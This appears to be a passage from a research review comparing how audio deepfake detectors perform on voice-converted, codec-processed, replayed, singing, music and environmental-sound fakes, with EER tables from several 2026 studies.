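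However, the definition cannot explain all of the errors. In one run, the four-label detector classified 683 of 2,000 converted genuine recordings as converted fakes, although it had a separate label for converted genuine speech. It mistook only 106 of 2,000 unconverted genuine recordings for fakes. Conversion made human and synthetic speech harder to tell apart.

The detector could barely detect short edits. When Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues converted only 10% of the speech in a recording, the EER for detecting the conversion was 47% to 48%. With half of the speech converted, it was 27% to 28%. The detector still separated human from synthetic sources with an EER below 4% in these tests.

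### Neural codecs left out of training

A neural codec can be applied to a recording or built into the synthesiser, and detectors perform poorly on codecs they were not trained on. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *What Survives the Codec Shift*, retrained four published detectors on fakes from six older synthesisers and six neural codecs, then tested them on a seventh codec, DAC. The detectors had EERs of 15.7% to 28.2%.

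They performed much worse in practice than those figures suggest. With thresholds chosen on the development data, they missed 70% to 79% of the fakes from the new codec. The fakes' scores had shifted towards those of genuine speech, a change that the EER largely doesn't reflect.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose removing the vocals with a music-separation program and describing the remaining sound with 127 summary statistics. Adding these statistics to a frozen XLS-R with an AASIST back end cut the EER on DAC from 18.6% to 6.1% and the share of missed fakes from 69% to 28%. A simple classifier using only the remaining sound did slightly better on DAC than one using XLS-R features (8.6% against 9.3%), but much worse on the whole test (13.9% against 4.8%).

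The remainder contains background sound, leaked speech and errors made by the separation program, and Xu and colleagues leave it to future work to find out which of these contains the evidence. If the evidence is mostly in the background sound, the method may depend on how these two corpora were recorded. The result also comes from only one held-out codec, so it needs to be repeated on others.

### Singing, music and environmental sound

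In *Can SSL Frontend Generalize to All-Type Audio Spoofing?*, Das, El Kheir and colleagues (2026) tested how far pre-training on speech limits XLS-R. They fine-tuned XLS-R and EAT, which was pre-trained on spectrograms of general audio, with the same back end.

| Front end | Trained on | Speech | Singing | Music | Environmental sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | Speech | 0.43% | 31.73% | 47.56% | 48.80% |
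| EAT | Speech | 1.10% | 46.79% | 49.97% | 29.72% |
| XLS-R | All four | 0.78% | 8.33% | 18.73% | 43.60% |
| EAT | All four | 1.14% | 12.26% | 0.17% | 2.80% |
| XLS-R and EAT, 18 layers each | All four | 0.74% | 8.16% | 0.02% | 3.32% |

A detector trained on fake speech is nearly useless on fake music and environmental sound. More varied labels help XLS-R with singing, which resembles speech, but its EER on environmental sound stays above 40%. XLS-R's pre-training must be part of the reason, since EAT learned the task from the same labels. Combining the two models gave the lowest average error, including on two further test sets, but the combined system is much larger.

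Training on other kinds of audio also improved speech detection. XLS-R's EER on In-the-Wild was 9.77% after training on ASVspoof 2019, 5.17% after training only on fake singing and 3.47% after training on all four kinds of audio. But when speech and environmental sounds overlapped and either could be fake, XLS-R's EER was 33.41% and EAT's was 13.04%, even after training on all four. Das and colleagues did not include such mixtures in the training data.

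### Raw-signal networks and self-supervised front ends on the same tests

On Müller and colleagues' re-recordings, detectors with self-supervised front ends had lower EERs than networks with sinc filters, but mainly because their EERs were already lower on the original recordings. Re-recording raised the EER of the three networks with sinc filters by 12 to 20 points and that of the two detectors with wav2vec 2.0 or XLS-R by 14 and 24 points, so pre-training gave no clear protection against the effects of re-recording.

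EchoFake allows a closer comparison, because Zhang and colleagues trained each detector on the same data. The table gives EERs on the EchoFake test with new speakers, synthesisers and devices.

| Training data | RawNet2 | AASIST | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 LA | 46.34% | 43.23% | 42.94% |
| EchoFake | 21.13% | 14.88% | 11.86% |

With the older training data, the front end made almost no difference. Training on replayed speech cut every detector's error by more than half, and AASIST's error came within about three percentage points of wav2vec 2.0's, though AASIST is roughly a thousand times smaller. Zhang and colleagues' wav2vec 2.0 detector may be weak for its kind, since its EER was 11.69% when trained and tested on ASVspoof 2019, where others are well below 1%. He and colleagues trained XLS-R with an AASIST back end on EchoFake and measured 8.17%, which suggests that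 pre-training has a somewhat larger advantage.

The Michigan team's SAFE experiments appear to favour pre-training more strongly, but the team trained WavLM on longer clips and more of them (about 200,000 recordings, against 25,380 for AASIST). AASIST scored 53.1% on unmodified audio and 58.9% on processed audio, against 81.0% and 81.9% for the best WavLM version. On laundered audio they scored 49.2% and 49.6%, no better than guessing.

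On speech sent over a telephone network in ASVspoof 2021, XLS-R alone did worse than sinc filters, and only RawBoost made it robust. Noise and echo also made it much less accurate in Spoof-SUPERB, where the detectors had not been trained on distorted speech. A self-supervised front end usually gives the lower error on processed recordings, but much of that advantage depends on whether its labelled training data contained similar processing.
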